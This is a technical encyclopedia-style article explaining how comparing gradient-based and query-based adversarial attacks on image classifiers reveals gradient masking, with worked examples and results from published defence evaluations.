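# Comparing gradient attacks with query attacks to detect masked gradients

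## Gradient attacks, query attacks and robust accuracy

Comparing gradient attacks with query attacks is a way to check measurements of adversarial robustness, the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A gradient attack uses the model's internals to compute how its error changes with each part of the input, then moves the input in the direction that increases the error. A query attack only submits inputs and reads the outputs. Because the gradient attack has far more information, it should normally find more errors. If the query attack causes errors on inputs where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was weaker than it could have been. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless for finding errors that still exist. Most work on this check concerns image classifiers.

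### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a picture of a panda that a model labels "gibbon" with high confidence after a calculated change too small for people to see. It appears in cleverhans' *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017) and comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For every value in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then shifted it in that direction by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

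Small changes to each input value can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so this increase can be large even when $\epsilon$ is very small. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

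Whether a changed input counts as an adversarial example depends on the threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, down to seeing only the model's answers. For images, the capability is usually a perturbation budget: the attacker may submit any $x'$ with

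$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon ,$$

where $x$ is the original input and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the budget. The letter $p$ selects the norm, that is, the way of measuring the size of the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm no single value may move by more than $\epsilon$; under the $\ell_2$ norm the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, is an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind match real attackers poorly. They defend them as precise enough to test, and think that a model which fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

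### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Its true value at budget $\epsilon$ is a worst case, taken separately for each of the $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big].$$

Here $f(x')$ is the label the model assigns, and the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. An input adds to the total only if the model is right at every point within the budget. Random testing gives a poor estimate of this quantity. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, whereas a competent attacker searches for one deliberately.

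Exhaustive search is hopeless. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can move by up to 8 levels either way there are roughly $17^{3072}$ candidates. So an evaluator runs an attack $a$, which returns one candidate $a(x_i)$ per input, and counts how often the model survives:

$$\mathrm{RA}_a(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big] \ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}(\epsilon).$$

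The inequality holds because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members. A successful attack finds an actual error, but an attack may fail either because the model is robust or because the search was poor, and the measured accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. Every attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. If a gradient attack succeeds on 400 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a query attack then succeeds on 30 of the remaining 550, the bound drops to 52%, and later attacks can only lower it further or leave it unchanged.

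Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the same point in terms of loss, the numerical measure of a model's error. They write $L$ for the average loss at the worst permitted input and $\hat{L}$ for the average loss at the inputs one attack finds. They call the difference $L - \hat{L}$ the model's obscurity to that attack. Nobody can compute it directly, since $L$ is unknown, but any stronger attack, such as a query attack that beats a gradient attack, gives a lower bound on it.

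Lower bounds on robust accuracy come from proof. Verification methods can sometimes prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget of a particular input, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues described them as often intractable even for networks of modest size. Most published figures are therefore upper bounds, and many have been loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one query attack. Under a version of the set that needed slightly more compute, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all cases but one, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. For each entry, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known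 accuracy, which can be lower if another attack has done better (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a general method for the inner search in the formulas above, with the loss standing in for the count of errors, because a loss varies smoothly and a right-or-wrong count does not. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget each step is

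$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, and $x^t$ the altered input after $t$ steps. The start $x^0$ is either $x$ itself or a random point within the budget.
- $L(\theta, x^t, y)$ is the loss of the model with weights $\theta$. It is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.
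- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, evaluated at $x^t$: one number per input value, for how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The weights stay fixed.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each number, so that every value moves by the same amount, up or down.
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it.

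For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. If a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. With a step size of 2 and a gradient that keeps the same sign, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. The attack also keeps every pixel within the range of valid images. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient's direction instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that. The method is called gradient descent because increasing the loss is the same as descending the negative of the loss. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a single step of size $\epsilon$ from $x$ is the fast gradient sign method, which was used in the panda example.

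Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. Their evidence came from networks with informative gradients. If the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the PGD update leaves the input at its starting point. If the gradient is nonzero but points in an unhelpful direction, the input moves without becoming adversarial. In both cases the attack fails and $\mathrm{RA}_a$ stays high.

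### Attacks that work from the model's outputs

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they need. A score-based attack receives the model's score for each class, such as a probability, and can measure how the scores change as it varies the input. A decision-based attack receives only the model's final label. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a different model, often one trained on similar data, and then tries them on the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a collection that includes 29 query attacks, used the same three headings.

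Score-based and decision-based attacks are both query attacks, and they compute no gradients through any model. Transfer attacks are harder to classify because they don't use the target's gradients but usually use those of another model.

Writers often use "black-box" for all of these, which causes confusion because the term describes what the attacker knows, while "gradient-free" describes how the search proceeds. An attacker who has the complete weights can still choose a gradient-free search. Uesato and colleagues treated the task as white-box but used SPSA where exact gradients were unavailable or useless. SPSA is a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from pairs of random probes. It reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, to below 10%, compared with 75% under the kind of attack used in the original evaluation.

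An evaluator checking for masked gradients normally runs the model on their own machine, with no limit on queries. They use the query attack as a second way to search the same set of inputs for the same errors, not to simulate an outsider. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found words like "black-box" so overloaded that they preferred to list what an attacker has: the architecture, the weights, the training data, the defence's random choices, or the ability to submit queries and see a given type of output.

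### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar stored example. The classifier's output stays constant over regions and then jumps, so an attacker has no slope to follow but can still find the jumps by other means.

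Papernot and colleagues ran an early form of this comparison. They trained a substitute model on labels obtained by querying the target, built adversarial examples on the substitute, and tried them on the target. Against a target trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15, the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 10.12% of inputs when run directly on the target. It succeeded on 38.54% when run on the substitute and transferred, even though the transferred attack used less information about the target. When the training budget was 0.3, the direct and transferred rates at the same attack budget were 0.91% and 1.31%. Against defensive distillation, a training method meant to smooth a model's outputs, the direct attack similarly failed while the transferred one worked. Papernot and colleagues suspected that distillation flattens the gradients close to the training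 points. These results all use a one-step attack, which evaluators no longer accept as a serious test, so they show masking against that attack but not how PGD would have performed.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defined obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking in which the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, whether or not the designer intended it. A network can also learn misleading gradients during training that its architecture doesn't require, as happens in some forms of training against one-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues described three kinds of obfuscated gradients: broken or incorrect gradients, such as those caused by a rounding step with no usable derivative; gradients that randomness makes unreliable; and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations.

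They then examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two defences with provable claims and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. They used new attacks to break six of these seven completely and one partially, within the threat model stated in each paper.

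| Technique | Images | Budget | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | yes | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | yes | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | yes | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | yes | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | yes | 0% |
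| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | yes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | yes | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | no | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | no | 15% |

The table cannot be used to rank the techniques because its rows use different images and budgets. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed for detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence. The table shows each technique alone, but thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend were also combined with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, kept 30% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training.

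In that last case, the inventors' own evaluation already contained a warning sign, since the defence had 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another model.

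## Why a query attack should not beat a gradient attack

The 13-point gap for thermometer encoding was a warning sign because a white-box attacker can do anything an attacker with less access can do, including building adversarial examples on another model and transferring them. Robust accuracy against a white-box attacker therefore cannot be higher than accuracy against an attacker with less access. The same reasoning applies to query attacks, because a white-box attacker can run those too.

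### The subset argument

Anyone who holds a model's weights can submit inputs to it and read the outputs, so every query attack is open to a white-box attacker. Let $Q$ be the set of query attacks and $W$ the set of all white-box attacks, with the same perturbation budget and no limit on computation. Then $Q \subseteq W$, and the minimum over the larger set cannot be higher:

$$\min_{a \in W} \mathrm{RA}_a(\epsilon) \ \le\ \min_{a \in Q} \mathrm{RA}_a(\epsilon).$$

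Suppose an evaluator runs a gradient attack $g$ and a query attack $q$ on the same model and test inputs, and $q$ leaves the lower accuracy. Then

$$\min_{a \in W} \mathrm{RA}_a(\epsilon) \ \le\ \mathrm{RA}_q(\epsilon) \ <\ \mathrm{RA}_g(\epsilon).$$

It follows that $g$, as the evaluator ran it, was not the best white-box attack, and that the accuracy it measured was too high.

Athalye and colleagues call the black-box threat model a "strict subset" of the white-box one and infer that white-box attacks should perform better. Carlini and colleagues write that they should perform "strictly better". The subset relation supports only "at least as well", since the two can tie. For example, Uesato and colleagues ran three gradient-free attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.5% accuracy, and all three reduced its accuracy to 0%, which no gradient attack can beat.

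A single test input can also show that the gradient attack missed an adversarial example. A query-only success is an input that the query attack breaks and the gradient attack does not. Anyone can verify one by checking that the change is within the budget and that the model mislabels the altered input. It shows that the gradient attack missed an adversarial example even if the query attack did worse overall, provided that both attacks faced the same model and budget and that the model gives the same answer each time.

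### Best attacks and particular attacks

The subset argument compares the best attack of each kind and does not rank particular algorithms. PGD does not include any query attack as a special case, so an evaluator who runs only PGD has left out the attacks the argument depends on. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) criticised the evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) on these grounds. The inventors of k-WTA, a defence whose activation function deliberately makes gradients useless, had tested transfer attacks but no score-based or decision-based ones. The paper argues that they had implicitly assumed gradient attacks are strictly stronger than query attacks, which is false for many classes of functions.

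PGD itself should win because it is more efficient. One backward pass through a network gives the slope of the loss for every input value. Measuring the same slopes by changing the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image one at a time, up and down, takes 6,144 queries per attack step. Probing along random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues reported that white-box attacks at a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, while query attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

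The gradient attack's advantage shrinks as the query attack runs longer. Tramèr and colleagues note that even decision-based attacks, which use only the final label, can match gradient attacks if the evaluator runs them until they stop improving. For a model with informative gradients, a well-run PGD attack should therefore win or roughly tie. If it clearly loses, uninformative gradients are an obvious possible cause, but the subset argument is not enough to identify the cause.

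### Other reasons a gradient attack can lose

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-ran the evaluations of several defences to find out why the original attacks had failed. They separated problems in the shape of the loss from problems in the way an attack searches it. Their results and those of Tramèr and colleagues supply examples of several explanations that compete with gradient masking:

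- Too few steps. One defence, an ensemble of networks, had 48% accuracy in its original evaluation against 10 steps of PGD. Against 100 steps it had 0%.
- A poor loss. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that detects adversarial examples, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With the usual cross-entropy loss the attack left 3% accuracy; with a loss computed from differences between the raw class scores it left 68%. Tramèr and colleagues found a deeper problem in other evaluations: a higher loss did not reliably mean a better attack, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could fail.
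- A coding error. Many implementations of PGD returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point was adversarial and the last one was not. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the four most widely used Python attack libraries of the time. In the original k-WTA attack, it discarded valid adversarial examples for 23% of the test images.
- An unlucky start. The search can settle on a local peak of the loss where the model is still right. According to Tramèr and colleagues, repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.
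- Inputs that cannot change smoothly. An attacker can replace one word with another but cannot move a word halfway towards its replacement. The gradient describes small changes that the attacker is unable to make, whereas a query attack can try the permitted replacements directly.

Some failures can be blamed on either the loss or the model's gradients, because whether a gradient is useful depends on the loss. Defensive distillation, for example, produces such extreme class probabilities that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes numerically unusable. Pintor and colleagues measured 99% accuracy when their attack used that loss and 0% when it used the raw class scores. The problem can also arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers trained on voting data that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Limited floating-point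 precision made their gradients exactly zero, and a modified loss based on the raw scores overcame the problem.

### Obscurity as a measure of what an attack missed

Obscurity, the true adversarial risk $L$ minus the risk $\hat{L}$ that an attack measures, covers all of these failures, because it measures how much the attack missed for any reason. For an attack $g$ on a model with weights $\theta$, it equals $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, g)$. Any other attack $q$ with the same budget also returns permitted inputs, so $\hat{L}(\theta, q) \le L(\theta)$. Subtracting $\hat{L}(\theta, g)$ from both sides gives

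$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, g) \ \ge\ \hat{L}(\theta, q) - \hat{L}(\theta, g).$$

The right-hand side contains only measured quantities. If $q$ is the stronger attack, it is positive and gives a useful lower bound.

When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and obscurity is a difference in percentage points. Uesato and colleagues applied this to a defence that compresses images as JPEG files before classifying them. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 15% when they transferred adversarial examples from the undefended network and 0% when they attacked the whole system with SPSA, so its obscurity to the transfer attack was at least 15 points. For another defence, which uses a trained network to clean up images, the bound was 75 points. The stronger attack there was ordinary PGD, run on the cleaning network and the classifier together. The gradients worked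 well but the original evaluation had not used them, so high obscurity does not prove that gradients are masked.

Comparing the two attacks input by input can give a better bound than comparing their averages. Suppose, as before, that a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and a gradient attack breaks 400 of them, leaving 55% accuracy. Suppose also that a query attack breaks only 300, including 30 that the gradient attack missed. The query attack alone leaves 65% accuracy, so the difference in averages gives no useful bound. But the two attacks together break 430 images, which raises the error rate from 45% to 48%. The obscurity to the gradient attack is therefore at least 3 points, the share of images that only the query attack broke.

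A small bound of this kind is weak evidence of masking. Uesato and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on 0.2% of images. They took this as support for the view that PGD is close to optimal on such models, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

An evaluator can also reason about obscurity before running any attack. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. This is often easier to answer than whether the model has any. For example, an attack that follows gradients through a rounding step would probably miss them.

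### Why finite probes can succeed where derivatives fail

A derivative describes how the loss changes over an infinitely small distance. A query attack compares the loss at points a finite distance apart. The two can disagree completely, as they do for a loss shaped like a staircase:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lfloor 20x \rfloor}{20}.$$

The brackets round down to a whole number. The loss rises by 0.05 each time $x$ passes a multiple of 0.05, and it is flat in between. At $x = 0.52$, $20x$ is 10.4, which rounds down to 10, so the loss is 0.5. The point lies on the flat step between 0.50 and 0.55, and the derivative there is 0. A probe of width $w$ centred on $x$ measures the slope

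$$\frac{\ell(x + w/2) - \ell(x - w/2)}{w}.$$

| Probe width | Loss at the lower end | Loss at the upper end | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

With a width of 0.001, both ends of the probe are on the same step and the measured slope is 0, like the derivative. With a width of 0.1, the probe crosses two jumps and gives a slope of 1, the overall slope of the staircase. Widths in between can give a slope above 1.

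Suppose the model makes an error once the loss reaches 0.6, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.1. Every point from 0.60 to 0.62 is an adversarial example. PGD started at 0.52 computes a gradient of 0 and never moves. An attack that follows the sign of the slope from the 0.1-wide probe, in steps of 0.025, reaches 0.62 after four steps and succeeds. A random start would put PGD on an adversarial example one time in ten, but it still could not move from where it started.

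The wide probe works because it measures the slope of a smoothed loss. If $\bar{\ell}(x)$ is the average of $\ell$ over the interval from $x - w/2$ to $x + w/2$, then its derivative is the slope formula above. Averaging turns the jumps into ramps. *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025) gives the version for many dimensions, in which two-sided probes along random directions give, on average, the gradient of the smoothed function. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) describes the same construction for an arbitrary non-differentiable function. More samples reduce the noise in the estimate but take more computation.

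Averaging exact derivatives over random points does not have the same effect, because the staircase's derivative is 0 wherever it exists, so the average is 0 too. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in simulated robotics, where contact between objects can make outcomes jump. Its simplest example is a function that steps from 0 to 1. Every exact derivative sampled from this function is 0, so the error can't be detected from variation among the samples. An estimate from function values is correct on average because it compares points on both sides of the jump.

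This can also happen when the loss has no true jumps. If each jump in the staircase is replaced with a steep ramp 0.001 wide, the slope is 50 on the ramps, which cover 2% of the line, and 0 everywhere else. The average derivative is 1, as it should be, but ten random samples will all be 0 about 82% of the time. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for cases like this, where a limited sample looks consistent but is far from the true average.

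k-WTA behaves in a similar way. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the input can change which values survive. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss for input changes of up to 0.1%, they saw stretches where the loss was roughly constant, separated by sudden jumps. The gradient gave the direction of change within one stretch but no information about the jumps. PGD with 400 steps found adversarial examples seemingly by chance. They then estimated the average local gradient from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. This reduced the accuracy of two k-WTA models on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 13.1% and 50.0% to 0% and 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues also describe a direct equivalent of the staircase: if someone rounds an ordinary network's class scores very finely, the gradients become zero or undefined, while finite differences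 still work.

The width of a probe also affects tests that compare gradients with measured slopes. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, makes this comparison at distances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on either side of the input, and treats close agreement as a sign of informative gradients. On the staircase at $x = 0.52$, all three distances give a slope of 0, which matches the useless derivative exactly. The gradients measured in *DRIFT* were far from zero, which rules out completely flat steps but not steps that each have a misleading slope of their own, as in k-WTA. The probes were also short for images. On a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a total change of length 0.01 in a random direction moves a typical value by less than a hundredth of one grey level.

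Wide probes also blur real detail in the loss, and estimates from random directions are noisy. In robotics, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) found that controlling this noise often matters more in practice than detecting jumps. The staircase shows that a query attack can beat a gradient attack where derivatives fail, but a particular query attack may be too noisy to do so.

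### How strongly a query win points to masking

Athalye and colleagues write that if a defence obfuscates gradients, attacks that do not use gradients often perform better. They add that the warning signs they list may not perfectly characterise all cases. Carlini and colleagues reason in the other direction, from the result to the cause, and call a white-box attack that does worse than a gradient-free one "strong evidence for gradient masking". Elsewhere in the paper they use the weaker phrase "often indicates".

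The probability that a query attack wins when gradients are masked is not the same as the probability that gradients are masked when a query attack wins. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all tested defences mask their gradients and that a query attack wins against 90% of those. If it also wins against 30% of the others, because evaluators run their gradient attacks badly, then 75% of query wins come from masked gradients. If better-run gradient attacks reduce that 30% to 3%, the share rises to 97%. A query win is therefore "strong evidence" of masked gradients only when the evaluator has run the gradient attack carefully.

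Papers that propose defences use the same sign. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) call it a "strong indication" of obfuscated gradients when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. Their black-box attacks transfer examples from a stand-in network without querying the target. Bender, Li and colleagues also interpret high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy as a mixture of obfuscation and real improvement. That interpretation goes further than the evidence, because black-box accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack might remove the apparent improvement.

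*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack, the query attack in AutoAttack, was weaker than each of the three white-box attacks, and offers this as one of several signs that its defence does not obfuscate gradients. The result fits that claim, but it would also occur if the query attack were too weak to expose a problem.

Pintor and colleagues describe how RobustBench automatically flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack yields a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. They caution that the flag will not catch every flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples with queries is harder and takes more computation than with gradients.

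## How a model's gradients come to mislead an attack

A model's gradients can mislead an attack because of a component its designers added, what the model learned during training, or rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The adversarial examples still exist in all three cases. Whether a query attack finds them depends on the fault, since some faults that defeat a gradient attack also defeat certain query attacks.

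### Steps without a useful derivative

Athalye and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that do not exist or are incorrect. A defence usually shatters gradients by passing the input through an operation that has no derivative, or whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Thermometer encoding is one such operation. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, which has a 1 for each threshold (0.1, 0.2 and so on) that the value exceeds. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it just past 0.7 changes the seventh digit to 1.

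If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 could push about 56% of them across a threshold. The gradient doesn't show which crossings would increase the loss. The inventors of thermometer encoding designed a version of PGD for the encoded values, which left accuracy at 50% on a network with the encoding but no adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding when computing gradients (a technique called BPDA) and reduced accuracy to 0%, or to 1% with about half the budget.

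As with the staircase loss, a score-based query attack needs wide probes. In the ten-level example, a probe that moves every pixel by 0.001 each way crosses a threshold in only about 2% of pixels, compared with 56% for a probe that uses the full budget. Decision-based attacks don't estimate a slope from tiny changes, so flat stretches hinder them less.

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression shatter gradients by rounding. Image quilting shatters them by replacing patches of the input with similar patches from clean images. In the original evaluation, the strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and its inventors' white-box attacks failed. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget in that evaluation. They also use the term "shattered gradients" for differentiable operations whose gradients do not lead towards high loss overall.

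### Random choices at test time

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an input. Each choice gives a slightly different network, so a gradient computed for one may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients.

One such defence resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331 at a random position. This gives 12,528 combinations. Its inventors attacked a small, fixed set of combinations at once, which left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. They averaged gradients over the random choices, a method called EOT, and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

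Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one random choice. Athalye and colleagues combined ten gradients at each step, which reduced accuracy to 9% with perturbations of up to 0.015 and to 0% with perturbations of up to 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical fault in which the defence divided by numbers very close to zero, making its gradients explode.

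Query attacks have no natural advantage against randomness. A finite-difference probe compares two outputs, and if the model makes a new random choice for each, part of the difference is noise. Suppose a probe changes the loss by 0.01, while the random choices make the loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker needs about 800 pairs of queries to reduce the standard error to 0.005, and that measures the slope in only one direction. A gradient attack also has to average, but each backward pass gives the slope in every direction. Decision-based attacks can also wrongly count an input as adversarial because of one random misclassification.

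An evaluator with full access can hold the random choice constant so that both queries go to the same network, but a change to the input that works for one choice may fail for others. If a query attack fails to beat the gradient attack on a randomised model, that is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

### Long chains of computation

A program computes the gradient through a sequence of steps by multiplying the steps' derivatives. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size (a vanishing gradient), while a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger (an exploding gradient). PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the signs of the gradient, so a uniformly small gradient does not by itself harm the attack. The attack fails when rounding errors make the signs unreliable or the gradient becomes exactly zero. A very large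 derivative may be correct but describe the loss only in a tiny neighbourhood.

PixelDefend has this problem because it repeatedly runs a generative model to move the input towards a more probable image before classifying it. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier and dismissed attacks through the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the difficult part with an approximation, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%. A query attack only runs the model forwards, so a longer chain of computation slows it down but doesn't make its measurements less accurate. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, a query attack called SPSA did about as well against PixelDefend as the attack by Athalye and colleagues.

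Defense-GAN searches a generative network's possible outputs for the image closest to the input, and classifies that image instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among these outputs. A perfect search would leave those examples unchanged, but the actual search disturbed many of them, so a second attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Defense-GAN's remaining 55% accuracy is therefore partly due to flaws in its search.

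More recent defences combine long chains of computation with randomness. Diffusion-based purification, for example, adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it over many steps. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing toolkit, summarises 2025 research in which the apparent robustness of such defences collapsed once evaluators computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random choices.

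### Masking from single-step adversarial training

Training can produce masked gradients in a model that has none of these components. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how this happens when the training examples come from a single-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method. That attack assumes that the loss is roughly linear around the input. Training rewards the model for having a low loss at the point $x_{\text{step}}$ that the attack returns, and a model can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget. Or it can bend its loss near the training images so that the linear assumption fails:

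$$L(\theta, x_{\text{step}}, y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. They demonstrated it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that other researchers had trained against a single-step attack with a budget of 16/256. They compared its error rates with those of an ordinary Inception v3:

| Attack | Ordinary model | Single-step adversarial training |
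|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step on Inception v4, transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The direct attack works much better than the transferred one on the ordinary model, but worse on the adversarially trained model. On the adversarially trained model, a random first step also works better than a first step along the gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the model's local gradients are worse than random directions. The random first step did not work better on Inception ResNet v2, a second network that they trained in the same way, where it caused an error rate of 37.5%, compared with 41.6% for two gradient steps.

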